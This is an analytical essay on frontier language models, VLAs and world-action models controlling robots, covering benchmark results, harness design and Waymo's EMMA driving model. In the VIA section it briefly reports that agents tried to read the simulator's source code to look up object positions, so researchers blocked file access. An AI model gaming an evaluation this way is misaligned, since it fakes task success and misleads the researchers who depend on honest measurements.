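| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 humanoid, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Ziplock bag task | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Dustpan task | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two arms with grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
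| | Assemble kits of tools | 78.9% |
| | General pick and place | 74.2% |

The two light-bulb scores are the most revealing. The robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew the bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw it in. The objects are the same and the instructions are nearly identical, so a robot that understands one task should understand the other. But screwing a bulb in requires lining up the thread and detecting, by touch or by camera, when it has caught. The gap must come almost entirely from movement and sensing, and knowing more about light bulbs would not close it.

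The simple grippers did better than the five-fingered hands, though on different tasks. A policy has to coordinate 22 independent joints in each SharpaWave hand. Picking things up from the floor was much harder than taking them from a shelf, probably because the humanoid has to crouch and keep its balance while it reaches.

Version 2.5 followed on 10 November, just over three months after version 2. Success at untying a bow rose from 0% with version 2 to 70% with version 2.5. In July, Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, described human-level dexterity as something the company was still working towards. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, says the new version has reached it, which is hard to reconcile with failing to untie a bow three times in ten.

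The 70% cannot be credited to a better backbone alone. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that, according to Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Argon served as a simulation engine and helped speed up development of version 2.5. The frontier model seems to have helped, but perhaps by generating simulated practice for the robot rather than by supplying pretrained weights. Google DeepMind has not shown how much each change contributed. It also reported 96% success on a much more uniform task in a factory trial with Mercedes-Benz.

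### How much the scores can bear

These are a company's own results on its own tasks, and most of the field works this way. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reviews 582 VLA papers from 2023 to May 2026 and concludes that benchmark scores often don't support the claims of progress based on them. It argues that a score is evidence of progress only if the benchmark separates the best models from one another, the metric captures the ability being claimed, other groups can compare their results, and success on the benchmark is informative about success in the real setting. It judges that current practice falls short on all four.

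LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, shows the problem with the first condition. Several recent models average above 98% on it, within about two points of each other. A difference that small can come from the random seed or the choice of which saved copy of the network to test. Strong models still score only about 40–55% on RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark with richer scenes, but fewer than 30% of the surveyed papers use harder tests like it.

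Success rate is the main measure in 98.3% of the papers and the only one in 57.9%. It doesn't distinguish a smooth movement from a violent one if both end with the cup in the sink. Only 16.7% of the papers report confidence intervals or something similar, and many real-robot studies make just 10 to 20 attempts per task. A robot that succeeds in seven of ten attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%. With so few attempts, a new model can beat an old one by 20 points through luck.

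High scores on short tasks can also be misleading about long ones. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will finish a 100-step job only 37% of the time.

The survey's findings on simulation are less negative than its headline suggests. SimplerEnv, which simulates specific real robot set-ups, predicted real results well for the robots it was built around, but not for newer general VLAs. A simulator can be a good guide within the range where someone has checked it against real robots.

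The criticism is weaker for tests that change one thing within a single laboratory, such as those by Lin and colleagues and the RT-2 test that discarded the pretrained weights, because both sides of the comparison use the same benchmark and scoring. It is strongest for claims that one company's robot is better than another's, or that the field has improved by a certain number of points in a year.

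### Predicting the future as well

A WAM is first trained on a large amount of video to predict the coming frames from the current one, usually by removing noise step by step, much as in flow matching. It is then trained on robot recordings, which pair video with commands, so that an added part learns which movement goes with which change in the picture. Some WAMs predict the frames first and then work out a movement that would produce them, while others generate frames and movement together. Predicting video takes a lot of computing, so one design, Fast-WAM, does it only during training.

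*Dream4ACT* (2026) compares π0.5, a VLA, with several WAMs on simulated two-arm tasks. The policies did equally well on easy tasks, and all of them grabbed a roller 100% of the time. Fast-WAM arranged blocks by size 94% of the time, compared with 49% for π0.5, and hung up a mug 58% of the time, compared with 18%. When the simulator varied the scene at random, Fast-WAM scored 98% on the blocks, while π0.5 fell to 26%. But π0.5 handed over a microphone about as well as the best WAM and better than the weakest.

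These comparisons are between whole systems that differ in more than their starting weights, and the results do not always hold on other robots. *Z-sight* (2026) tests policies on a simulated humanoid and finds that Fast-WAM and ordinary VLAs both do much worse when the target's position changes at random. Its own policy, which predicts a compressed description of the space ahead while it computes the movement, is less affected. In a task that involves walking between tables and picking something up, it succeeded 84.4% of the time, against 38.9% for the next-best policy. The advantage here seems to come from looking ahead while the robot acts, a step that Fast-WAM skips to save time.

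A better matched experiment takes one VLA and adds prediction to it. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) did this in four ways and tested each version on a real Franka arm, with 40 attempts at each of four tasks. The plain VLA succeeded 45.0% of the time, and the four variants between 56.3% and 73.8%. Over 160 attempts, the weakest variant's gain is barely large enough to rule out luck, but the best variant's gain is well beyond that. The best variant gained most on the two tasks the paper classes as dynamic, where success rose from 28.8% to 65.0%, compared with 61.3% to 82.5% on the static tasks. This makes sense, because predicting what will happen next should help a robot most when things are happening around it.

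This suggests that predicting the future adds something VLMs lack, which fits the expectation in the NVIDIA post that hybrids will win. It does not show that video is a better base than language, because every variant was still built on the VLA.

Prediction improves some kinds of movement more than others. *Beyond Actions* (2026) tests policies on a simulated benchmark of dexterous tasks, where π0.5 succeeded 63.67% of the time with one arm and 9.73% with two. It almost never unlocked an iPad or completed an assembly task. A policy that also learned to predict the targets of its coming operations succeeded more often overall (50.97% against 39.15%) and on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle (29.33% against 5.33%), but its success on the iPad and assembly tasks stayed below 10%. In one set of runs examined more closely, failures became rarer on tasks that need coordination between the arms, but failures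 on tasks that need precision rose from 51.3% to 58.7%.

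## Whether a general language model can control a robot itself

Until the autumn of 2026, frontier models mostly failed at direct control. When Anthropic tested language models on simulated robots, they finished some navigation and handling tasks if they supervised a pretrained controller or had simple tools, but mostly failed when they had to control the joints themselves. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of them completed more than 5.5% of its attempts on the LIBERO-40 benchmark.

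Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that GPT-6 Astra changed people's expectations. After OpenAI's launch videos showed it building 3D models of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission, people wondered whether a model so good at spatial tasks could also control a robot. The following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave Astra a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy. After five rounds the painting was, in Williams's view, astonishingly good. One demonstration gives little evidence of how often the model would fail, but several research groups published controlled tests within weeks.

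### One cycle of direct control

*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes how GPT-6 Astra controls a two-armed robot on a wheeled base in EBench, a simulated benchmark of 26 household, shop and factory tasks. One cycle of the control loop goes as follows.

1. The harness sends the model three colour pictures, one from a camera that overlooks the scene and one from a camera on each wrist. It adds the position and angle of both grippers, how far each is open, where the base stands and how much simulated time has passed.
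2. The model replies with one or more waypoints. A waypoint is a place for a gripper or the base to go, with a duration for the movement and a setting for the gripper. The model also gives a short reason for the command.
3. Software fills in the path between the robot's current position and the waypoints. The result is an action chunk, which the simulator carries out.
4. The harness sends new pictures and readings, and the model decides again.

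For example, if a mug is on a counter, the model might move the right gripper to ten centimetres above the handle and write that this gives the wrist camera a better view. After receiving the next pictures, it might move the gripper two centimetres to the left and then lower it.

The cycle repeats until the model stops or the robot runs out of simulated time, which is limited to between 50 seconds and nearly three minutes depending on the task. The model's computing time does not count toward this limit. The model gets no depth measurements or exact object positions, so it has to judge distances from flat images, as the trained policies in the same comparison do.

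The controlling model does get written help. The prompt recommends general routines, such as lifting an object one centimetre after closing the gripper to check that the gripper is holding it. For each task, a separate copy of GPT-6 Astra also wrote a description from one recorded demonstration, with 10 to 18 pictures and the accompanying commands. The researchers told the controlling model to adapt the procedure to the new scene instead of replaying the coordinates.

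The harness that Zhang and colleagues built also reports the angles of the arm joints. If the model outputs an invalid position, the harness returns an error and lets it try again. In both systems the model sets the gripper's position but does not directly control the joints, which ordinary software moves.

### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, introduced a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot and 18 tasks on real robots. The simulated tasks test five abilities:

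- generalisation, which means doing a task despite new lighting, backgrounds and up to 25 pieces of clutter
- memory, such as picking the object that matches one that has already gone past on a conveyor
- precision
- long tasks with many steps
- "open" tasks, which depend on understanding freely worded instructions

A non-profit foundation, AI MMLab Club, maintains the leaderboard.

In September 2026 Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on all 42 simulated tasks, 50 times each. At every turn the model could only move the grippers or give up. It had no ready-made "pick" or "place" command, because that would have solved part of the task for it. Astra succeeded in 472 of 2,100 attempts (22.48%), a higher rate than any of the 40 public policies on the leaderboard. The best of them, DM0.5, succeeded in 19.34%.

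Using the same harness as Astra, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% of attempts, and DeepSeek-Flash, a Chinese model tested on a smaller sample, succeeded in 1.92%. The harness therefore cannot explain why Astra succeeded about 25 times as often as GPT-5.5.

The average hides large differences between abilities.

| Ability tested | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.50% | 10.95% |
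| Open instructions | 31.00% | 2.08% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% |
| Long tasks | 8.25% | 19.50% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% |
| Average | 22.48% | 19.34% |

Astra's first place depends partly on how the benchmark weights these abilities. If long tasks and precision counted double, DM0.5 would lead Astra 19.0% to 17.8%.

The gaps are even larger on some individual tasks. Astra solved an equation and arranged the answer in 40% of attempts, and no public policy ever did. But Astra never completed a mahjong task on which the best policy, GalaxeaVLA, succeeded 90% of the time. In a recorded episode of that task, Astra chose the right tile to match its opponent's, so choosing the tile was not the problem, at least there. On other tasks, it knocked over a tower of blocks while reaching for the next block and missed objects on a moving conveyor.

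The comparison was not perfectly even. The language models received a text describing each task and how the benchmark scores it, but the public policies had not. However, the researchers ran Astra at medium reasoning effort and allowed it only 100 replies per attempt, so it might do better with higher effort and more replies. Over 340 matched attempts, Astra succeeded slightly less often when it was shown a demonstration of the same task in another layout.

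In October, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested Astra on RoboDojo with their own harness in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, and it scored a similar 26.92%. It scored 76.0% on RoboTwin 2.0, an easier two-armed benchmark. They then wrote a set of tasks with simple instructions but awkward movements, in which the robot has to turn an object while moving it or line it up exactly. Astra succeeded at these 11.1% of the time. On real robots, it picked and placed objects reliably in basic tasks, but its overall success rate was 40% and it never succeeded at some of the tasks that required constrained movements.

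### The same robot with stronger models

In *VIA*, success rates rose with stronger models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's models went from 38% with Terra 5.6 to 73% with Sol 5.6 and 100% with Astra. With Claude Code as the agent, Anthropic's went from 43.3% with Sonnet 5 to 65.0% with Opus 4.8 and 85.0% with Fable 5.

On the hardest tasks, the weaker models already planned well enough, and the stronger ones did better because they saw and placed objects more accurately. One task was to build a T from three blocks, with two resting side by side on top of the third. All the agents worked out that turning the bottom block by 45 degrees would give the upper ones more support, but most then failed to place the upper blocks accurately enough, since the task tolerates an error of only about 8 millimetres. Terra succeeded once in ten attempts, Sol three times and Astra every time. Success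 at fitting a square nut over a peg rose from 0% to 30% to 100% across the same three models.

On a real wheeled robot, Astra succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts at five tasks, such as putting a toy lion in a drawer and wiping a mark off a table. In its one failure, it reached for the stem of a lamp instead of the thin chain beside it, which was the same colour. In one wiping attempt, holding the wipe did not clean the table well, so the model dropped the wipe and pushed it around with the closed gripper.

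These results look far better than RoboDojo's, mainly because the tasks were easier. The VIA robots also had only one arm to coordinate, and they measured depth. The three Codex models differ in both size and generation, so the test does not show which mattered. The researchers had to block file access because the agents would otherwise try to read the simulator's source code and look up where the objects were.

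### Against policies trained for the task

EBench compares Astra with eight policies trained on 6,600 demonstrations of the benchmark's own tasks. Astra had a description of one demonstration per task. All nine faced the same kinds of test, 510 episodes in total, with new objects, new backgrounds and reworded instructions.

| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5 | 41.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, direct control | 46.7% |
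| InternW0-Δ, a WAM | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra with π0.5 | 53.0% |
| OpenWAM-α, the best trained policy | 55.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra with InternW0-Δ | 56.0% |

Astra came third among nine controllers when it controlled the robot directly. It scored highest on short tasks, at 73.2%, and its results varied least across the kinds of novelty. It scored 27.3% on long tasks and 11.3% on high-precision tasks that involve contact. The study gives two reasons for the failures. First, the robot moves for a long time between sets of pictures, so errors build up unseen. Second, the model has to infer from flat pictures exactly where two surfaces will touch.

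Some of the weakness on long tasks may simply come from accumulated errors. A job made up of four short tasks, each with a 73.2% chance of success, would succeed about 29% of the time, close to the rate Astra achieved.

In the last two combinations, the model could hand control to a trained policy for a number of steps and then take over again. The best combination beat both of its components, and the number of tokens used per success fell by more than half. But it led OpenWAM-α by only 0.7 points, and with 510 episodes a difference of several points could be due to chance.

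The combinations also failed in ways that better engineering might fix. The model handed most of the work to the trained policy, even on tasks where that policy rarely succeeds. The policy then followed the instruction for the whole task instead of the model's intended next step. When the model took control back, it often failed to keep the gripper closed and dropped the object.

### How much the harness contributes

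In *Embo-Harness*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured how much a harness changes the result. They started with a plain harness for GPT-6 Astra, changed one feature at a time and kept each change that helped. They tested each version in 60 attempts, three at each of 20 simulated tasks from the RoboLab benchmark.

| Harness, with each change added to the last | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Starting version | 43.3% |
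| Action chunks of 8 time steps instead of 15 | 58.3% |
| Highest reasoning effort instead of medium | 65.0% |
| Sharper pictures | 83.3% |
| Permission to send several actions in one reply | 90.0% |
| A trained VLA proposes each action and Astra corrects it | 96.7% |

With only 60 attempts, a gain of six or seven points in a single step could be chance, and keeping the best version at each stage tends to favor lucky ones. But the same model's success rate rose from 43.3% to 90.0% without a trained policy, a gain that luck cannot explain. On all 120 RoboLab tasks, the finished harness scored 83.3%, compared with 57.1% for the strongest earlier system, and it succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts on a real robot.

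Neither asking the model for a written plan first nor giving it a list of reminders drawn from earlier failures improved its performance. Better visual input helped most, and removing the wrist camera cut success from 65.0% to 30.0%.

How a harness uses a trained policy matters as much as whether it uses one. When Wu and colleagues let Astra choose whether to act itself or delegate to the VLA, success fell from 90.0% to 58.3%, because Astra delegated most actions even when the VLA was wrong. The same mistake appeared in EBench. When Astra instead had to review every VLA proposal and could correct it, success rose to 96.7%.

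The Galbot Team (2026), in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, also had Astra review proposals from a policy, π0.5, and found that the policy's value depends on what it has learned. On ten RoboDojo tasks that π0.5 had been trained for, Astra alone succeeded in 26% of 50 attempts and the pair in 48%, while the published results for π0.5 alone work out at about 16%. On ten RoboLab tasks that π0.5 had not been trained for, it succeeded in only 36% of attempts alone, and Astra did slightly better alone (98%) than with π0.5's help (92%).

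A trained policy had its clearest advantage on robot hands with fingers. On ten simulated tasks, such as hanging up a mug and standing an egg upright, the team scored each attempt out of 100, with credit for partial progress. Astra alone averaged 16.6, a π0.5 policy with 100 demonstrations per task averaged 44.2, and the two together averaged 61.6. Astra changed only about 12% of the movements in the combined system, mostly after a missed grasp or a dropped object. On its own, Astra sometimes closed all the fingers at once and pushed the object away.

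### What goes wrong in an attempt

A success rate does not show why a robot failed, so *AgentRoboCritic* evaluates individual actions. Its harness requires GPT-6 Astra to output an immediate goal with every command, such as "lift the eraser", and a second model compares that goal with pictures taken before and after the action. The second model was also GPT-6 Astra and might have judged its own actions too leniently, so people independently labelled 400 actions as a check. The model's judgments agreed closely with theirs.

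Across 12 benchmarks, Astra acted on the wrong object or in the wrong order in only 0.2% of its failed actions. Most failures were physical. The gripper missed the object or lost hold of it, parts did not line up, or the arm bumped into something. The mahjong example fits this pattern, and so does Claude's control of Anthropic's robot dog. Claude could steer the dog to the right place behind a beach ball but could not make it nudge the ball home.

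Astra often recovered from these errors. It had corrected 57.7% of all failures by the end of the attempt, and 49.8% of its successful attempts included a failed action that it later corrected. This is an advantage over policies that only imitate demonstrations, because a mistake may leave such a policy in a scene unlike any in its recordings, where one error leads to another. Attempts with one or two failed actions still succeeded less often (40.3%) than attempts with none (75.1%). Astra also corrected poor alignment less often than missed grasps.

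### Tasks that depend on touch

Brooks argues that robots cannot learn skilled handling without touch data, which raises the question of whether an unmodified frontier model can do jobs that depend on force and touch. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation in *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*. They used fingertip sensors that record touch as images of how the sensor's surface deforms. Astra accepts images, so they added these to the camera images.

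On one set of eight tasks, Astra succeeded 93.8% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the best specialist policy. On a second set of eleven, it succeeded 81.8% of the time, compared with 68.7%. Adding the touch pictures to the camera images raised Astra's success rate at pushing in an HDMI plug from 50% to 80%, while no specialist policy in the comparison exceeded 28%. It also raised Astra's success rate at pulling out a key from 30% to 90%. In the second set, the touch pictures hardly changed the average, which was already 80.6% without them. Astra succeeded at sorting objects by weight only 40% of the time with touch, compared with 89% for the best specialist.

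This is the strongest evidence against the view that delicate contact requires a model trained on touch, but most tasks had only ten test scenes, everything was in simulation, and the specialists' scores come from other published runs. Astra's prompt also included one to three successful demonstrations of each task, cut into short segments with their touch pictures and commands. On EBench, where it also had a demonstration, it succeeded in only 11.3% of high-precision tasks. The two tests used different robots and tasks, so it is unclear why the results differed.

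### The November models

Two new frontier models were applied to robotics in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions substantial progress on robotics evaluations. On RoboDojo's simulated tasks, Fable 5.2's reported score is 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra's is 29.8%. Zhang's and Zhou's groups measured lower scores for Astra, 22.48% and 26.92%, presumably because of differences in harness or scoring. Those differences amount to at most about seven points, so they are unlikely to explain the 35-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra.

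OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, tested it on Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks for real two-armed robots. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), the model succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. XDOF ran six identical robot stations side by side and repeated each task 30 times, for 480 attempts, and people marked the errors and collisions. Over that many attempts, the 21.6-point rise is not due to chance.

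GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot or unfold a T-shirt in this test. Earlier models had failed to unfold the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts. Cloth and string are hard for robots because they change shape whenever the gripper touches them. According to 量子位, XDOF now expects that models will soon score too high on Ember-0 for the results to distinguish them.

This is close to the evidence that ameliakmichael argued was missing, a large gain on the same robots and tasks within days of a frontier release. The robots are still unreliable, since they failed most attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's reported 97% success rate on the easiest tier of real-arm tasks is disputed, and easy tasks are a poor guide to hard ones in any case. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the leading language model completes only about 10% of the hardest tasks on real robots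 in a version of RoboDojo, and each success takes roughly half an hour and costs $115 in model fees.

Humanoids are a separate test because they also have to walk and use two hands. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten scenes with new rooms and layouts. A full success scored 100, and partial progress earned partial credit.

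GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 71.0, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol averaged 53.7. GPT-6.2 Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, including every attempt to play a melody on a toy piano, add numbers on an abacus and fit a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal without trouble. But together the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and they got no laundry into the washing machine.

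So the models could work out a sum and press the right keys, but they could hardly load a dishwasher, which Figure's Helix 02 has done on video. The evidence is mixed for ameliakmichael's claim that humanoids are much harder for frontier models to control than simple robots. The Galbot Team found that balance still needs a specialised controller. When GPT-6 Astra had to specify detailed body movements for a walking robot, it did not reach the goal in any of its five attempts at an obstacle course. With pretrained controllers controlling the body, it beat the published baselines on 13 of 30 simulated humanoid tasks.

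### Playground's index

Playground combines results from many robot benchmarks into one rating, the Robot Intelligence Index. Individual benchmarks differ in difficulty and do not all cover the same models, so it is hard to judge the overall pace of progress from any one of them.

The index works like a chess rating. A lead of 400 points means tenfold odds of scoring higher than the rival on the same benchmark, so for a lead of d points:

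odds = 10^(d/400)

On 23 November GPT-6.2 Astra had a rating of 2051, while π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024, had about 1250. Each 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of scoring higher by 10, so on a benchmark that tested both, GPT-6.2 Astra's 801-point lead gives it odds of about 100 to 1, or about a 99% chance of scoring higher.

These are the odds that one policy scores higher than another, not a measure of how much better it works. A policy that always finished 3% of its tasks would win every comparison with one that always finished 2%, though neither would be reliable enough to use in a kitchen.

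The leader's odds rose by a factor of 2.4, or about 150 points, from August 2025 to August 2026, and then more than ninefold, or about 380 points, in the next three months. The odds doubled about every five months over the whole two years, but have doubled about every five weeks since September. A doubling is worth 120 points, so the leading model's gains have gone from about 24 points a month to about 24 a week.

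The trend covers only three months, and two releases account for nearly three quarters of the rise. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out within eight days of each other and together added 281 points. The next few months could look quite different.

Playground also reports a measure that is easier to interpret, the share of tasks the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. On the five benchmarks it has tracked since January 2025, this share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Dedicated robot models kept improving at the slower two-year rate. Language models now hold the top two places and account for nearly all of the faster improvement.

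Playground runs the index and publishes the analysis under its own name, without individual authors. It also invites model makers to request evaluations, so it has an interest in companies caring about their ranking.

### Did the labs train their models on robots?

If frontier models improved at robot control only because they became better in general, that is a very direct kind of transfer. If OpenAI and Anthropic trained their latest models on robot tasks, as Playground thinks they did, part of the gain comes from that training.

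Playground argues that because language models often control robots by writing code, their robot ratings should follow their coding ability. Across 21 models they mostly do, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly. Playground then fitted a trend to the 13 models released before October and compared the newer ones with it. GPT-6.2 Astra rated 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, and Fable 5.2 rated 190 points higher. Also accounting for a general intelligence index barely changed these gaps, to 362 and 186 points.

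Between Google's Gemini 4 Argon and the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, the average coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding percentile rose from 79 to 86 and the robot rating by 317 points. Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra are about equally good at coding, but only GPT-6.2 Astra is far above the trend, so something other than coding ability separates them. Playground believes fine-tuning for robot use explains the difference, though it concedes that public results cannot yet identify the cause.

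Wu and colleagues studied GPT-6 Astra's behaviour to find out where its skill at robot control came from. VLAs and WAMs typically learn to produce joint angles or a path in small time steps, so a model that had learned robot control the same way should do best when it produces movements in those forms. Astra could do so, but it succeeded more often when it gave only the gripper's final position and left the path to software. When a task called for joint angles, it produced them directly in only about 30% of cases and otherwise usually wrote code to calculate them.

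When asked only to estimate where objects were, Astra did better with sharper pictures and more reasoning, and its success at handling objects improved in broadly the same way. Its estimates were off by about the same distance as the gripper missed by in failed grasps. This suggests that Astra can control a robot mainly because it can work out from pictures where things are, rather than because of learned habits of movement.

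The two findings are compatible. Wu and colleagues studied the September model, while the models far above Playground's trend came out in November. A lab could also have trained a model on robot tasks without teaching it joint movements, for instance by rewarding it for naming the right place to grip. That would improve the same ability that Wu and colleagues found to matter, and their tests would not show where the improvement came from.

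Playground's inference has a similar gap. Tests of coding and general intelligence measure little of a model's ability to locate a cup handle to within a few millimetres, so a model whose vision had improved sharply would be above the trend, just as one trained on robots would. Anthropic lists vision among the improvements in Fable 5.2. OpenAI employs people who work on robotics, which makes robot training plausible there but is not evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra was trained on robots.

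The evidence, then, better supports the explanation that GPT-6 Astra's ability to control robots comes from general spatial ability and is a by-product of work on other things. If the same is true of the November models, robot control should keep improving whenever vision and spatial reasoning do, even at a lab with no interest in robots. The gains should also be smallest in tasks where seeing is not enough, such as catching a moving object or coordinating fingers.

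If Playground is right, the gains still rest on general pretraining, because years of work on dedicated robot models had not produced gains this large. But the recent pace of progress would depend on how much the labs spend on robots and what data or simulators they have. Frontier models would be turning into very large VLAs, and "no robot-specific training" would mean only that the testers had not added any. Scores on public benchmarks could also overstate progress on other tasks if the training included tasks like those in the benchmarks.

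Repeating the Embo-Harness experiments on GPT-6.2 Astra would help separate these explanations. So would a test on a robot with an unusual body or an unfamiliar way of taking commands, which a lab is unlikely to have trained for. OpenAI and Anthropic could settle the question more quickly by publishing how much robot training their models received.

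## What made driverless cars work

Driverless taxis are the clearest commercial success of embodied autonomy. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, launched its first driverless service in Chandler, Arizona, in 2020, according to Video Highlight's *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo*. GPT-3 came out the same year and could handle only text. Foundation models therefore cannot explain how the service began, but they might explain how it spread, because Waymo has since rebuilt its software around large pretrained models.

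### Separate stages or one network

Early self-driving cars ran on a chain of separate programs, which engineers call a modular design. Suppose a cyclist is approaching a parked van.

1. Perception finds the cyclist and the van in the sensor data and works out their positions, sizes and speeds.
2. Prediction estimates where they will go next. The van will stay put, and the cyclist will probably swing out around it.
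3. Planning chooses a path for the car, in this case one that slows down and leaves room.

Dmitri Dolgov, now Waymo's co-chief executive, worked at Stanford on a driverless car that competed in the 2007 Urban Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA held in a mock city on an abandoned air base. In *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024), he recalls that the car's software had separate parts for perception and planning, plus some AI that had nothing in common with today's.

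If a modular car passes too close to a cyclist, engineers can check whether perception missed her, prediction got her path wrong or planning left too little room. But each stage receives only what the previous one passes on. If the perception stage has no way to report that the cyclist has glanced over her shoulder, the prediction stage cannot use the glance. The number of modules also grows. Waymo once had separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and recognizing when a light turned green, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the result as impossible to maintain at scale.

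End-to-end driving replaces the chain with one network that goes from sensor input to the car's path. In the stricter sense of the term, the network turns camera pixels into a path or steering command with no intermediate output that a person could check. Dolgov uses a looser sense on John Collison's podcast Cheeky Pint, in which the training signal must be able to pass back through every layer so that each part learns whatever helps the final driving decision. A network can meet this condition and still output the positions of cyclists. Waymo's current system is end-to-end in Dolgov's sense but not in the stricter one.

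### EMMA, a driver built on Gemini

Waymo has also built a driver close to the strict version. In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 Nano-1, a small version of Google's general model, to drive. They chose a general model because it had learned about the world from far more than driving logs. In a talk published by AI Engineer, one of EMMA's developers described a rare and dangerous road event that Gemini had identified correctly.

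EMMA receives video from cameras around the car, a routing command such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions written as text. It outputs a path, also as text, much as RT-2 did with robot movements. In one example, the car is moving at about 4 metres per second and the command is to go straight. EMMA produces 25 points, one for every fifth of a second over the next five seconds. The first point is 0.83 metres ahead and the last is 31.83 metres, so the car would roughly double its speed.

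Training needs no human labels because the car's recorded path serves as the correct answer. Hwang and colleagues scored each model by the distance in metres between its predicted path and the recorded one. They compared three starting points for EMMA on nuScenes, a public dataset.

| Model | Average error over 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| EMMA from random weights | 0.37 m |
| Ego-MLP, a small network that sees only the car's own motion | 0.35 m |
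| EMMA from Gemini's weights | 0.32 m |
| EMMA from Gemini's weights, pretrained further on Waymo's driving data | 0.29 m |

Gemini's weights cut the error of Waymo's EMMA model on nuScenes by about 14%, and Waymo's data cut it by another 9%. The Gemini result is the cleanest published measurement of how much a general model's weights helped a Waymo driving model. But nuScenes has only about six hours of training data, and pretrained weights usually help most when other data is scarce, so the comparison does not show how much they would help a company that already has Waymo's data. The score is also a poor test of driving, because a network that could not see the road scored within 0.03 metres of EMMA with Gemini's weights.

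Waymo's data mattered more on a second, internal test. When planning five seconds ahead, EMMA with Gemini's weights had an error of 0.681 metres, compared with 0.628 for Wayformer, a specialised planning model. Pretraining on Waymo's own driving data brought EMMA's error down to 0.610 metres, below Wayformer's. Wayformer had better inputs, including a map and object positions that relied on laser measurements, while EMMA had only cameras and the car's own history.

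Hwang and colleagues also built EMMA on a different VLM, PaLI-X, which gives some evidence on whether a better VLM makes a better driver. With PaLI-X the five-second error was 0.797 metres, 0.116 metres more than with Gemini. The choice of VLM therefore mattered, though pretraining on Waymo's data reduced the gap to 0.070 metres.

EMMA improved further when it wrote out its reasoning before the path. It described the scene, including weather and road type, located the objects that mattered, described what they were doing, and chose one of 12 simple decisions, such as "keep speed, then brake". All four steps together improved planning by 6.7%. The decision alone improved it by 3.0% and the important objects alone by 1.5%, while the scene description added nothing. With reasoning and Waymo's data together, the five-second error fell to 0.543 metres, 13.5% below Wayformer's.

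The dataset behind these gains held 203,117 hours of driving, about 20 times the robot data that π0 learned from. Performance was still improving when the researchers trained on all of it. But even this much ordinary driving contains very few of the events that matter most. At an average of 20 miles an hour, it would cover about four million miles, and human drivers in Waymo's cities have a serious-injury crash only about once every five million miles.

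Hwang and colleagues were open about EMMA's limits:

- It could use at most four video frames, so it had little memory of what had just happened.
- It could not use lidar, which measures distance with lasers, or radar.
- It needed more computing power than a conventional system.
- Its written reasons usually matched its path, but nothing guaranteed that they would.
- Testing it properly would take a realistic and expensive simulation of everything its cameras see.

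Waymo (2024) announced EMMA as research, and it did not become the company's driver. On Cheeky Pint in March 2026, Dolgov said that a VLM fine-tuned this way drives remarkably well in normal conditions but is "orders of magnitude away" from what a car needs to drive with nobody at the wheel. He thought it might be enough for a driver-assistance product, where a person watches the road and takes over. Waymo did keep the idea of using a Gemini-trained model to interpret the scene, as one part of a larger system.

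### Waymo's mixed design

Waymo (2024) introduced the larger system as the Waymo Foundation Model, which combines Waymo's own driving AI with the general knowledge of VLMs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes the model more fully.

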